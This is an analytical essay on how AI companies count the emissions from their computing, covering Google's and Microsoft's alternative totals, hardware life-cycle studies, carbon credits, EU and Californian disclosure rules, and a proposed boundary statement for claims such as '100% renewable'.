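Ernst & Young warns that different but acceptable ways of measuring can give materially different results, and that Scope 3 figures rest on many estimates and assumptions. A 20% error in Google's capital goods emissions would be about 1.8 million tonnes, nearly two-thirds of its market-based electricity emissions. Trends are more reliable than single-year totals, since Microsoft recalculates earlier years when it changes its methods significantly. But any part of the figure estimated from spending will rise with server prices.

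### Google's "ambition-based" total

Google's total for 2025 can be any of three numbers.

| What the total includes | Million tonnes |
|---|---|
| All reported emissions, with location-based electricity | 31.2 |
| All reported emissions, with market-based electricity | 18.8 |
| Google's "ambition-based" emissions | 14.5 |

Google calculates the third total to track its climate targets, which it calls ambitions. It starts with the 18.8 million tonnes and makes two kinds of adjustment to Scope 3, which together remove about 4.3 million tonnes.

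ESG Dive reports that one adjustment excludes emissions from some food purchasing and some of Alphabet's purchased goods and services, on the grounds that they are "peripheral" to Google's core operations or that Google has little influence over them. The other subtracts reductions attributed to certificates that Google buys for part of its suppliers' electricity and for aviation fuel made from sources other than petroleum. The GHG Protocol doesn't currently recognise these reductions.

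The exclusions can't explain the whole gap. Food and other purchased goods and services belong to a category that totals 4.0 million tonnes and includes the manufacture of Google's phones and other devices, which is hardly peripheral. Certificates must therefore account for at least 0.3 million tonnes of the gap, and probably much more.

Google's reason makes sense for a target, because a company that wants its managers to cut emissions should hold them responsible for things they can change, such as the design of a server. It's a weaker reason for leaving emissions out of a total, because a company's lack of influence over a supplier doesn't make the supplier's emissions smaller.

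The exclusions hardly affect the trend. The narrower total rose by 18% in 2025, to 81% above its 2019 level. The broader total of 18.8 million tonnes rose by 16%, to 82% above its 2019 level, according to Holmberg (2026) in *Google, Amazon emissions rise sharply, driven by AI boom*.

They matter more when Google compares its emissions with something else. Google's paper *AI's Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)* (Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) gave the company's "total emissions" in 2024 as 11.5 million tonnes. If the full market-based total of 18.8 million in 2025 was a 16% rise, the full total for 2024 was about 16.2 million. Brandt wrote that nine Google products helped other people cut an estimated 41 million tonnes in 2025, roughly three times Google's own emissions. The ratio is 2.2 against the full market-based total and 1.3 with location-based electricity. The 41 million also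 depends on an estimate of what users would have emitted without the products.

Microsoft has a similar second total, based on what it calls "management's criteria", of 20.3 million tonnes for fiscal 2025, against 21.1 million under the GHG Protocol's rules. Most of the difference comes from Xbox consoles and Surface computers. The GHG Protocol's rules count the electricity that the devices sold in a year will use over their lifetimes. Under its own criteria, Microsoft counts the electricity that all the devices in use consumed that year and subtracts the renewable electricity it has bought for them.

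That subtraction came to about 1.0 million tonnes in fiscal 2025 and nothing the year before. Without it, the 25% rise in Microsoft's total emissions would have been 31%.

### Life-cycle studies of chips and models

Company totals combine AI hardware with offices, ordinary servers and game consoles. Researchers have also assessed individual chips and models.

*Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2022) puts the emissions from training a 176-billion-parameter language model on a French supercomputer at 50.5 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. That total consists of 24.7 tonnes for the electricity the training itself used, 14.6 tonnes for the electricity that kept the machines switched on, and 11.2 tonnes (22%) for a share of the emissions from making the machines.

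That percentage depends heavily on the grid. France gets most of its electricity from nuclear plants, and the researchers used a figure of 57 grams of carbon dioxide per kWh for its grid. On a grid that emitted 400 grams, electricity for the same training run would have caused about 276 tonnes of emissions, and manufacture would have been 4% of the total. The researchers also assumed the machines would last six years. If the supercomputer centre had replaced them after three, manufacture would have been 36% of the total on the French grid.

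*Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (Schneider, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a similar assessment by Google researchers of five types of the company's own AI chips, called TPUs, from the extraction of raw materials to disposal. Emissions per unit of computation fell threefold between an older chip and a recent one. Google reported that electricity accounted for more than 70% of a chip's lifetime emissions, so a chip that does more work per kWh can save more emissions than its manufacture causes. The researchers had internal company data, which makes their estimates more detailed but harder for outsiders to check.

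Mistral's assessment of its Large 2 model covered server manufacture as well as training and use. It put the model's emissions at 20,400 tonnes after training and 18 months of use. This total is more informative than the 1.14 grams per response that Mistral also published, because it includes the one-off emissions from creating the model.

### Hardware life and the grid figure

The invented campus shows how much two assumptions can change manufacture's share of emissions. Making its servers emitted 300,000 tonnes, and the campus uses 876,000 MWh a year. The lowest emission factor in the table, 65 grams per kWh, is Google's market-based average for 2025.

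| Emissions from electricity (grams per kWh) | Servers last 3 years | Servers last 4 years | Servers last 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 22% | 18% | 12% |
| 100 | 53% | 46% | 36% |
| 65 | 64% | 57% | 47% |

An owner's claim that manufacture is a minor part of the campus's emissions could be true in the first row and false in the third, even though the servers and their electricity use are the same in both.

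The choice can also affect when the owner replaces servers. Replacing them every three years instead of every six would raise manufacturing emissions by 50,000 tonnes a year. If electricity emitted 400 grams per kWh, the new servers would make up for this by saving 125,000 MWh a year, or 14% of the campus's electricity. If the owner counted electricity emissions as zero because of clean power purchases, no efficiency gain would make up for the added manufacturing emissions. If those purchases didn't lower emissions, that owner would keep inefficient servers running to report a lower total.

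In practice, operators often use efficient new chips to do more computing, so the electricity saving may not appear on the meter.

Reusing old parts lowers manufacturing emissions without this trade-off. *Responsibly building the AI future* (Smith and Nakagawa, 2026) reports that Microsoft reused or recycled 92% of its decommissioned servers and components. This combined percentage doesn't show how much manufacturing Microsoft avoided, because reusing a memory module saves making a new one, while recycling it recovers only some of the metal.

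### Dividing the hardware among models and customers

A server may train one model, run experiments for another and then answer prompts for years. Dividing its manufacturing emissions among these uses requires choosing an allocation rule.

Luccioni and colleagues divided it by time:

share of manufacture = emissions from making the server × (hours used ÷ hours of use expected over its life)

"Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM" puts the emissions from manufacturing a server, without its AI chips, at 2,500 kg of CO2 equivalent. It assumes the server will be busy for 85% of six years, or about 44,700 hours, which gives 0.056 kg per busy hour. If the server were busy only half the time, the figure would be 0.095 kg. The calculation also depends on a forecast, made at the time of training, of how long the server will last. If the owner keeps it for two extra years, the estimate for a model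 trained long before should fall.

The developer must also decide which runs belong to a model. Suppose a cluster's manufacturing emissions come to 12,000 tonnes a year, and the developer uses 20% of the cluster's time for a model's final training run, 30% for tests and abandoned attempts, and 50% for answering prompts. The final run accounts for 2,400 tonnes, or 6,000 with the tests and abandoned attempts included. The larger figure better measures what it took to produce the model, though some of the tests may also help the developer build the next one.

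Spreading training emissions over a model's responses requires another forecast, of how many responses it will give. If half of Mistral's 20,400 tonnes came from training and its users received 5 billion responses, training would add about 2 grams to each, more than the published 1.14 grams. With 50 billion responses, it would add 0.2 grams. A developer could therefore truthfully report lower training emissions per response for a popular model than for a little-used one, even if both were trained on the same machines for the same time.

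A cluster's manufacturing emissions can be divided among cloud customers by hours used or by payments. Suppose two labs each use half of the cluster's hours, but one pays $600 million and the other, with a negotiated discount, pays $200 million. Dividing the 12,000 tonnes by hours gives each lab 6,000. Dividing by payments gives the first 9,000 and the second 3,000. Hours are the better basis here because the discount doesn't change the emissions from making the servers. A lab can use this method only if the cloud company shares the data.

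A chip factory's emissions can appear in the chipmaker's Scopes 1 and 2, in Google's Scope 3, and in the Scope 3 of a lab that rents Google's servers, so adding the three reports would count those emissions three times.

### Avoidance credits and removals

Companies can also buy offsets against their hardware emissions. An avoidance credit pays someone to emit less than they otherwise would, for instance by leaving a forest standing. A removal credit pays someone to take carbon dioxide out of the air, by planting trees or by using machines that capture it for storage underground.

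Google claimed carbon neutrality from 2007 to 2022 by using carbon credits to cover the emissions that remained after its efficiency measures and renewable energy purchases. It stopped subtracting credits in 2023. Fortune (2024) reported that Google had moved to a goal of net zero by 2030, and explained that a company can become carbon neutral without cutting emissions at the source.

Google still plans to use credits. ESG Dive reports that it will start counting removals and "superpollutant" credits in 2030, and will publish its method beforehand. Superpollutants are gases such as methane that warm the climate much more per tonne than carbon dioxide. Google has contracted for 1.38 million tonnes of removals and over 1 million tonnes of superpollutant reductions. Its target is to halve its 2019 emissions, which would leave about 4 million tonnes a year on the narrower measure. The contracts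 signed so far would cover roughly seven months of those remaining emissions.

The number of credits earned for destroying a superpollutant depends on the period over which a company compares its warming with that of carbon dioxide. A tonne of methane causes about 28 times as much warming as a tonne of carbon dioxide over 100 years, and about 80 times as much over 20 years. A project that destroyed 1,000 tonnes of methane could therefore earn about 28,000 credits using the 100-year figure or about 80,000 using the 20-year figure.

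Microsoft's former claim to carbon neutrality covered only Scopes 1 and 2 and business flights, which made up at most 4% of its total emissions in fiscal 2024. The claim did not cover the 6.29 million tonnes from capital goods that year. When the company dropped spot certificates, it also stopped buying removal credits from existing projects on the spot market.

Microsoft still aims to be "carbon negative" by 2030. It plans to cut Scopes 1 and 2 almost to zero, cut Scope 3 by more than half from its 2020 level, and remove the rest. The Scope 3 cut would leave less than about 6.2 million tonnes, but capital goods alone now cause 9.0 million. By 2050 Microsoft wants to have removed as much carbon dioxide as it has emitted, directly and through its electricity use, since its founding in 1975. Removing all 20.3 million tonnes of its fiscal 2025 emissions would cost about $6 billion a year at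 an assumed $300 a tonne, or 2% of its revenue. Microsoft could probably afford that, but the companies that capture carbon dioxide and store it permanently deliver far less than 20.3 million tonnes a year.

### Whether to subtract credits

Supporters of subtraction can point out that some emissions can't yet be avoided. A data centre owner who needs concrete this year can't wait for zero-emission cement, and paying to remove as much carbon dioxide as the concrete's production emits does more for the climate than removing none. Early buyers may also help make removal cheaper. According to ITPro's *Google, Anthropic, and others pledge $915m for carbon removal*, a group that also includes Stripe, Shopify, Salesforce and H&M Group will spend the money through Frontier to show researchers and investors that customers exist. At $300 a tonne, $915 million would buy about 3 million tonnes of removal,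 a third of one year of Google's capital goods emissions.

The strongest evidence against subtraction concerns the quality of credits. *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) reviewed studies of projects that had issued almost a billion tonnes of credits and estimated that less than 16% of those credits represented real emission reductions. If the owner of the invented campus bought 400,400 average credits from these projects to cover its electricity and hardware, the real cut would be at most about 64,000 tonnes. The estimate covers avoidance projects such as cookstoves, wind farms and forest protection, so it doesn't apply to machines that capture carbon dioxide, whose output engineers can measure.

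Even if every avoidance credit were genuine, only removals could balance emissions that continue indefinitely. Suppose two companies each emit 1,000 tonnes, and one pays the other to stop. The first can then report zero, but the atmosphere still receives 1,000 tonnes. Once the second company has nothing left to cut, the first has no more avoidance credits to buy.

Carbon removals vary in how long they last. Some of the carbon dioxide from a gas turbine stays in the atmosphere for many centuries, while a planted forest may burn down after forty years. A company that offsets turbine emissions with trees postpones some of the warming, but its net emissions won't stay at zero unless someone replaces any trees that are lost.

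Price is a rough guide to the difference. If the campus paid $50 per MWh for electricity, its annual bill would be about $44 million. Covering all its emissions would add about $2 million with credits at $5 a tonne, or $120 million with removals at $300 a tonne. Either would let the owner report zero, but the credits would give the owner almost no reason to use less electricity, while the removals would nearly quadruple the annual bill.

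A company can reasonably subtract permanent removals from emissions it can't yet avoid, if it has cut the rest. The case for subtracting avoidance credits is much weaker, because most of those that researchers have studied avoided less than promised. A company that still wants to buy them could report the payment on a separate line, as some accounting experts propose for the emissions that clean power contracts avoid.

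### Construction materials in building rules

The zero-energy definitions of 2006 and 2010 compared a building's operating energy with its renewable supply and left out the energy needed to make its concrete, steel and solar panels. This simplification was reasonable while ordinary buildings used far more energy in operation than in construction. It becomes less reasonable as the operating balance approaches zero, because making the materials then accounts for most of the remaining net energy use.

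Governments have begun to include the emissions from making building materials in their rules. Since 2023 Denmark has limited the life-cycle emissions of new buildings larger than 1,000 square metres, initially to 12 kg per square metre a year over 50 years, counting materials and operating energy together. Since 2024 California has required designers of large commercial buildings to reduce the emissions of their materials. Designers can reuse part of an existing structure, show that the design causes at least 10% less emissions than a comparable building, or choose products with emissions below set limits. The European Union's 2024 directive requires owners to disclose life-cycle emissions for new buildings over 1,000 square metres from 2028 and for all new buildings from 2030.

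Denmark's building rules spread the emissions from materials over 50 years, while a company that follows the GHG Protocol counts them in the year of purchase. A Danish designer can also weigh the emissions that better insulation saves against the emissions from making it, because both count towards the same limit.

A data centre's structure would fall under such rules, but its servers would not, because they are equipment that the occupant installs and replaces. Google's 2.3 million tonnes of emissions from data centre construction in 2025 would come to 46,000 tonnes a year if spread over 50 years. If most of the remaining 6.7 million tonnes from its capital goods came from equipment that lasts six years, that would add about 1.1 million tonnes a year. A rule written for buildings would therefore cover about 4% of the combined annual total.

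## Whether a claim should have to state what it counts

A company can count its electricity and hardware by any of several accepted methods and then publish a single phrase, such as "100% renewable". A required boundary statement would still let the company choose its method, but the company would have to state beside any public claim about the emissions of its AI computing how it had made each of the five choices, from where it measured energy to which credits it subtracted.

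### The case for requiring a statement

The owner of the invented campus can report emissions of 0, 122,600 or 350,400 tonnes for the same electricity. A reader who sees only the zero can't tell whether that figure is based on new wind farms or an old dam.

Targets have the same problem. In November 2026 Amazon said it aimed to cut the carbon intensity of its electricity (emissions divided by electricity use) by 65% between 2019 and 2030, according to *COP31 AI pledge draws little support from US tech giants* (2026). Amazon could calculate this from either its market-based or its location-based emissions, and in 2025 the market-based figure was 83% lower. The target could be demanding or fairly easy, depending on which figure Amazon uses.

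Public goals also need to state what they count. In June 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on AI companies to disclose their environmental impacts and to run all data centres on renewable energy by 2030 (Schonhardt 2026, *UN chief urges AI industry to quit fossil fuels*). Google and Amazon already claim 100% renewable electricity on an annual count, so by that measure they have already met the renewable energy goal. By Google's hourly measure, its data centres were at 65% in 2025.

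Companies don't reliably explain such claims unprompted. In *The AI Climate Hoax*, a report from campaigners, Joshi (2026) checked the evidence behind prominent claims that AI will help the climate. Only 26% of those claims cited published academic research, and 36% cited nothing. The claims concern emissions that AI might avoid elsewhere, so the findings are only indirect evidence about how companies describe their own computing.

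### The Harvard estimate of American data centres

Outsiders have to estimate the emissions of particular data centres. Dominici (2026) reports in *The Hidden Energy and Carbon Footprint of the Data Centers Powering AI* that the United States has no authoritative public list of its largest data centres, and that operators rarely publish how much power each one draws. Her team at Harvard compiled its own list of 403 sites, checked each one against satellite images, and deliberately did not rely on companies' sustainability reports. The team estimated that supplying these sites with electricity emitted 25.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide between May 2024 and April 2025, about as much as Denmark emits in a year.

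A June preprint of the study by Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026), *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, sets out the method. The researchers first estimated electricity use:

electricity = power capacity × share of capacity in use × 8,760 hours

The sites had an average capacity of 39.9 MW, or about 16,100 MW in total. The researchers couldn't observe how hard each site was running, so they tried four values for the share of capacity in use, from 48% to 70%. These gave estimates of 68 to 99 million MWh of electricity a year, with a central estimate of 82 million. They then assumed that each site drew on every power plant in its grid region in proportion to the plant's yearly output, so a plant that generated 10% of a region's electricity supplied 10% of the electricity for the data centres there. By this method, 54% of the electricity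 came from fossil fuels.

The published range of 21 to 31 million tonnes reflects uncertainty about the share of capacity in use, which operators can read from their meters. The emission factors were a larger source of uncertainty. A February draft, *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026), put the total for the same 403 sites at more than 52 million tonnes. The central figure was 45 million in the June preprint and 25.7 million in the version published in November.

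The electricity estimate was the same in June and November, so the 43% fall must have come from the emissions assigned to each kWh. The June figure implies about 545 grams per kWh, and the November figure about 313. The fuel mix supports the lower one. Coal supplied 15% of the electricity and gas 38%, and American plants emit very roughly 1,000 grams per kWh from coal and 400 from gas. That comes to about 305 grams per kWh overall.

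The study also uses one particular boundary, which counts the grid mix over a year and excludes hardware and the operators' contracts. Contracts and certificates reduce the combined Scope 2 emissions of Google, Microsoft and Amazon by 81%. If they did the same for the 403 sites, the operators would report about 4.9 million tonnes instead of the study's 25.7 million.

In *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution* (Borenstein and McDermott, 2026), several outside experts said modelling was reasonable because companies aren't open about their power use. Fengqi You, an energy systems researcher at Cornell, said, "We cannot manage environmental impacts effectively without reliable measurements and disclosure."

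A boundary statement would have met only part of that need. The researchers wanted each building's electricity use, and a company could describe the boundary of a worldwide claim without publishing those figures. But a statement required to include location-based emissions and electricity use would have given them a total to check their model against. Google's report for 2025 suggests this could be useful, because the company used 32 million MWh in North America that year, equal to two-fifths of the Harvard team's central estimate for all 403 sites in the year to April 2025.

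### Objections to a required statement

Large companies can point out that their reports already contain both Scope 2 figures. Reporting has also improved, according to ITU's *Tech sector emissions, energy use grow with rise of AI* (2025), which covers a review of 200 digital companies by the UN's technology agency and the World Benchmarking Alliance. A boundary statement would take little work for a company that already publishes both figures, and it would help because few people who read a claim in an advertisement or a news story look up a reviewed schedule. A lab that rents its computing may not publish an emissions report at all.

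Commercial secrecy is a stronger objection, because electricity use can reveal how much computing a lab does. If a lab disclosed that a training run used 50,000 MWh, a competitor who assumed 1.4 kW per chip, including cooling, could infer about 36 million chip-hours, or 15,000 chips running for 100 days. But most of a boundary statement consists of choices, such as whether the company netted its use by the year or by the hour, which reveal nothing about the amount of computing. Where numbers are needed, the company could give emissions per unit of electricity. The invented campus would publish 0 grams per kWh for a year's purchases, 140 for purchases matched by the hour, and 400 for the local grid. These figures would stay the same if the campus doubled, so they would hide its growth as well as its size. Companies that already publish their totals should therefore continue to do so.

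A small developer may struggle to get the information, because the cloud company holds it. The duty would apply only to developers that made a claim. A developer that repeated its cloud company's claim could name the company, give the method behind the figure and add that it had bought no clean power itself. Some small developers might drop accurate claims to avoid the trouble. Regulators could reduce that loss by making cloud companies give customers the figures and by accepting "not known" as an answer, as long as the developer stated what was missing.

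Another worry is that a figure such as 122,600 tonnes looks exact, although the Harvard estimate fell by 43% between two versions and companies' hardware figures depend heavily on assumptions. A company could round its figures and give a range, as the Harvard team did. It can still say exactly whether it subtracted credits and whether it counted its servers, since neither depends on an estimate.

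Environmental groups fear that labels will replace emissions cuts. Haberler's *Beyond Fossil Fuels, Antalya Yapay Zeka Taahhüdü'nde yeterli güvence görmüyor* (2026) reports that the campaign group Beyond Fossil Fuels warned that a new international pledge on AI could amount to a green seal of approval for large technology companies. The digital companies in the ITU review became more open while the sector's emissions kept rising, so disclosure doesn't guarantee cuts. Emissions might have risen just as fast without it, though.

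This risk is greatest for ratings and badges, which companies can display as an achievement, unlike a boundary statement. A boundary statement would help reduce emissions mainly indirectly, by letting readers tell a real cut from a change in accounting. A company that started buying certificates could report a fall as misleading as the tenfold rise that Microsoft reported when it stopped buying them.

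### Claims that a statement can't repair

Some critics would go further and ban certain claims. They argue that most people see only the headline, so a boundary statement would let a company keep a misleading claim and defend it by citing the small print. The seventeen researchers who backed hourly matching also think disclosure is not enough.

This objection is right about claims that an honest explanation would contradict. If a company advertises a chatbot as "carbon neutral" because it bought avoidance credits, an accurate explanation might have to add that most of the claimed reductions probably didn't happen. If so, the company should drop the claim.

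Other claims are accurate but narrow, and an explanation can make their limits clear. "We bought as much renewable electricity as we used this year" is true of the invented campus, but "Our servers run on 100% renewable electricity" is false because the campus gets 35% of its electricity from the ordinary grid mix. A regulator could ban the second wording and allow the first.

If companies buy clean power partly for the right to advertise it, a ban on those claims would give them less reason to buy it. That would do little harm where they buy certificates and credits that change little, and more harm where they sign long-term contracts that get new plants built. This is a reason to ban claims that rest on cheap credits first, and to be slower to ban claims about contracted power.

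### What European law requires

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, to document each model's known or estimated energy consumption. A developer that doesn't know the figure can estimate it from the computing resources it used, according to *Energy and resource efficiency* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator.

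Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). On its form, they report the energy used in training, in MWh, and describe how they measured or estimated it. For the model's use after training, they report only a benchmark of the amount of computation. A developer that can't estimate training energy because its computing or hardware supplier withheld critical information can enter "N/A" but should disclose what kind of information it lacks. Regulators see the energy figures only on request and must keep trade secrets confidential.

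Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, complained that the "N/A" option breaks the Act's binding text and makes the duty unenforceable, according to *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application* (Bertuzzi, 2025). His argument has some force, since the Act already provides a way to estimate an unknown figure. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry in February 2026. *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (European Ombudsman, 2026) reports that she closed it in October.

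Even a complete form wouldn't explain a claim about emissions, because emissions also depend on the grid that supplied the electricity. The public wouldn't see the MWh either, though that could change. The Commission has consulted companies on how to measure AI's energy use and on a possible energy and emissions label, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*.

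The EU's reporting rules for data centres come closer to covering the choice of supply. Under the 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive and a 2024 regulation that implements it, operators of data centres with at least 500 kW of computing equipment must report their total electricity use to a European database each year. They must also split their renewable supply into energy backed by certificates, power purchase agreements and on-site generation. The public can see only aggregate data from the database, and operators can withhold trade secrets from what they publish themselves. The rules apply to a site's operator, so an AI lab that rents servers does not have to report.

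In September 2026 the Commission adopted a scheme that rates larger data centres from A to G for energy and water efficiency (CircleID, *EU Sets Sustainability Labels for Larger Data Centers*). The European Parliament and the Council then had two months to comment, according to Telecompaper's *EU approves data centre energy labelling scheme*. The scheme is meant to precede minimum performance standards (Holt, 2026, *The EU will force data centers to disclose their energy and water use*). An efficient data centre can run entirely on coal power, so a good efficiency grade doesn't support a claim about emissions.

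Directive 2024/825 prohibits companies from telling consumers that a product has a neutral, reduced or positive effect on greenhouse gas emissions if the claim relies on offsets. Member states had to apply it from 27 September 2026. "Product" includes services, so a company can't use offsets to sell a chatbot subscription as "climate neutral". The directive also bans claims about a whole product or business that are true of only one part of it. It allows claims about future performance, such as "net zero by 2030", only if the company has a detailed public plan that an independent expert regularly checks.

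The directive directly regulates claims based on carbon credits and indirectly regulates which emissions a claim counts. Advertising a chatbot as "zero-carbon" based on its electricity alone might break the rule on partial claims. Energy certificates aren't offsets, so "100% renewable electricity" probably falls outside the offset ban, although the general rules on misleading advertising still apply. The directive protects consumers, so it doesn't cover what a lab tells business customers.

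### What American law requires

The two American laws that matter most here are both Californian. Senate Bill 253 requires companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their emissions under the GHG Protocol. The state's air regulator set 10 August 2026 as the first deadline for reporting Scopes 1 and 2, and Scope 3 follows in 2027. In November 2025 a federal appeals court blocked a companion law on climate-related financial risk while it considered a challenge, but it left Senate Bill 253 in force.

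The law applies to private companies, so it covers OpenAI and Anthropic as well as the cloud companies. Its Scope 3 requirement partly closes the gap that lets labs leave out rented computing. Under the GHG Protocol, companies must also report both Scope 2 figures and keep offsets out of them. But the law governs annual reports, so a lab could comply and still advertise "100% renewable" with no explanation.

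California's Assembly Bill 1305, in effect since 2024, comes closer than any other existing law to requiring companies to state the boundary of a net-zero claim. A company that operates in California and claims there to be "net zero", "carbon neutral" or something similar must explain on its website how it determined that the claim was accurate, how it measures progress, and whether a third party has verified the data. If it used offsets, it must identify each project and give its type and location. Penalties can reach $2,500 a day for each violation, up to $500,000.

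The law lets the company decide what its explanation contains. It doesn't specifically require the company to state the hour or grid of any clean power, or to address hardware. The law may not cover a claim of "100% renewable electricity" unless the claim implies that the company has no net emissions or has cut them significantly. The explanation is also on a website, so someone who hears the claim elsewhere may never see it.

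The Federal Trade Commission's Green Guides explain which environmental marketing claims the agency is likely to treat as deceptive. They cover marketing to businesses as well as to consumers. The current text dates from 2012 and isn't law, so the agency would have to prove in each case that a claim was deceptive.

Under the guides, a company shouldn't make an unqualified renewable energy claim if fossil fuels power any part of its service, unless it has matched that energy with certificates. The guides therefore accept certificates bought separately from the power, and set no condition on when or where a plant generated the certified power. They also advise sellers of offsets to disclose if the emission cuts won't happen for two years or more. Their most useful rule for a boundary statement is that any qualification should be clear, prominent and close to the claim it qualifies.

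### The Antalya pledge

The ITU and Türkiye, the host of the COP31 climate talks, launched the *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge* on 16 November 2026. The pledge lists four kinds of action, including using more low-emission power and supporting the assessment and reporting of AI's environmental effects. By its own terms it is voluntary, and it creates no new obligations. Governments can also tick an option to "progressively request" that AI providers disclose data on energy and environmental impact.

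The pledge had 90 endorsers at its launch, including nine countries. Alibaba was the only big technology company among them, according to *COP31 AI pledge draws little support from US tech giants*. South Korea was the only one of the nine countries that uses a lot of AI. In World Resources Institute's *WRI STATEMENT* (2026), its chief data and AI officer said the pledge lacked accountability mechanisms and called for mandatory disclosure of AI companies' energy and water use.

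A company could sign the pledge without settling any of the five choices. The pledge refers to "zero- and low-emission energy" but sets no rule on which purchases count, so a signatory could increase its share of such energy by buying certificates from an old dam. The pledge does refer to common methods, and ITU (2026) says its new guidelines for measuring AI's full environmental footprint will support the work. Signatories will review progress at each year's climate talks until 2030.

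The table summarises how far each rule reaches.

| Rule | Force | Does it reach a lab's claim about its computing? | Which of the five choices it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | No, only energy records that regulators can request | Where energy is measured, in part |
| EU data centre reporting | Binding from 500 kW | No, only the site operator's data | Measurement, supply and a yearly period |
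| EU Directive 2024/825 | Binding | Yes, if the lab makes it to consumers | Credits, and emissions in part |
| California SB 253 | Binding above $1 billion in revenue | No, only the company's annual totals | Emissions, with both Scope 2 figures and no offsets |
| California AB 1305 | Binding | Yes, for "net zero" and similar claims | Credits in detail, the rest as the company sees fit |
| FTC Green Guides | Guidance | Yes | Supply and credits, in part |
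| Antalya pledge | Voluntary | No | None |

None of the seven requires hourly figures. A lab that tells business customers in Texas that its models run on "100% renewable electricity" would be subject only to guidance on the wording of that claim.

### A boundary statement for the invented campus

Suppose the owner of the invented campus advertises "zero-emission electricity". A full boundary statement could fit in a short table.

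| Choice | What the claim counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Where energy is measured | 876,000 MWh at the campus's meters, including cooling | Fuel for the backup generators |
| Which supply counts | 876,000 MWh under contracts with wind and solar farms | The power that the grid actually supplied in hours when the farms produced too little |
| Period | One full year | Hourly matching, which covers 65% of use and gives about 123,000 tonnes |
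| Which emissions count | Purchased electricity, at the market-based figure of zero | About 350,000 tonnes at the local grid average, and about 50,000 tonnes a year from making the hardware |
| Credits | None | Nothing |

The owner could use a shorter version in an advertisement: "Over the year, we bought as much wind and solar power as we used. It covered 65% of our use when matched hour by hour. Our electricity caused about 350,000 tonnes of emissions, based on the local grid's average emissions rate. This doesn't include making our servers, which adds about 50,000 tonnes a year. We used no carbon credits."

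The owner should also list the date of each contract and the date construction of each plant began. Whether a contract caused a plant to be built is a matter of judgement, but an auditor can check the dates, and a contract signed when a plant was already running can't have caused its construction.

Pless and Torcellini's building classes use a single letter to state part of what a claim counts, and the letter is short enough to keep in a headline. But it identifies only the supply boundary, and all the classes use a yearly balance and leave out hardware. The next table compares three ways for the owner to claim zero.

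| How the owner reaches zero | Building class | What the boundary statement would show |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts with new wind and solar farms | NZEB:D, if the owner also installs the panels that fit on the site | 350,400 tonnes at the grid average, with the farms' dates |
| Certificates from a fifty-year-old dam | None | 350,400 tonnes at the grid average, with the dam's age |
| Gas turbines on site and purchased credits | None | About 394,000 tonnes from the turbines, less the same number of credits |

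The classes separate the contracts from the other two methods but don't distinguish the dam from the gas turbines. A boundary statement would show both differences, but readers would have to make their own comparison, and a journalist might quote the claim without the statement.

The two approaches could work together. A regulator could require a few fixed words in the claim, as the US Department of Energy did when it kept a separate label, "REC-ZEB" rather than "zero energy building", for owners who rely on certificates. The campus would then advertise "zero-emission electricity (purchased, yearly count, hardware excluded)", with the full statement next to it or one click away. Fixed wording would also prevent the confusion caused when Microsoft used "matched" for two different formulas.

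A lab that rented a quarter of the campus would need its own statement. Its share of the electricity would be 219,000 MWh, or 87,600 tonnes of emissions at the grid average. Hardware would add 12,500 tonnes if the owner allocated the manufacturing emissions by hours of use. The lab could repeat the owner's zero, but it would have to add that the owner had bought all the clean power. If the owner refused to share the hardware figure, the lab would write "not known" in that row and name the company that held the data.
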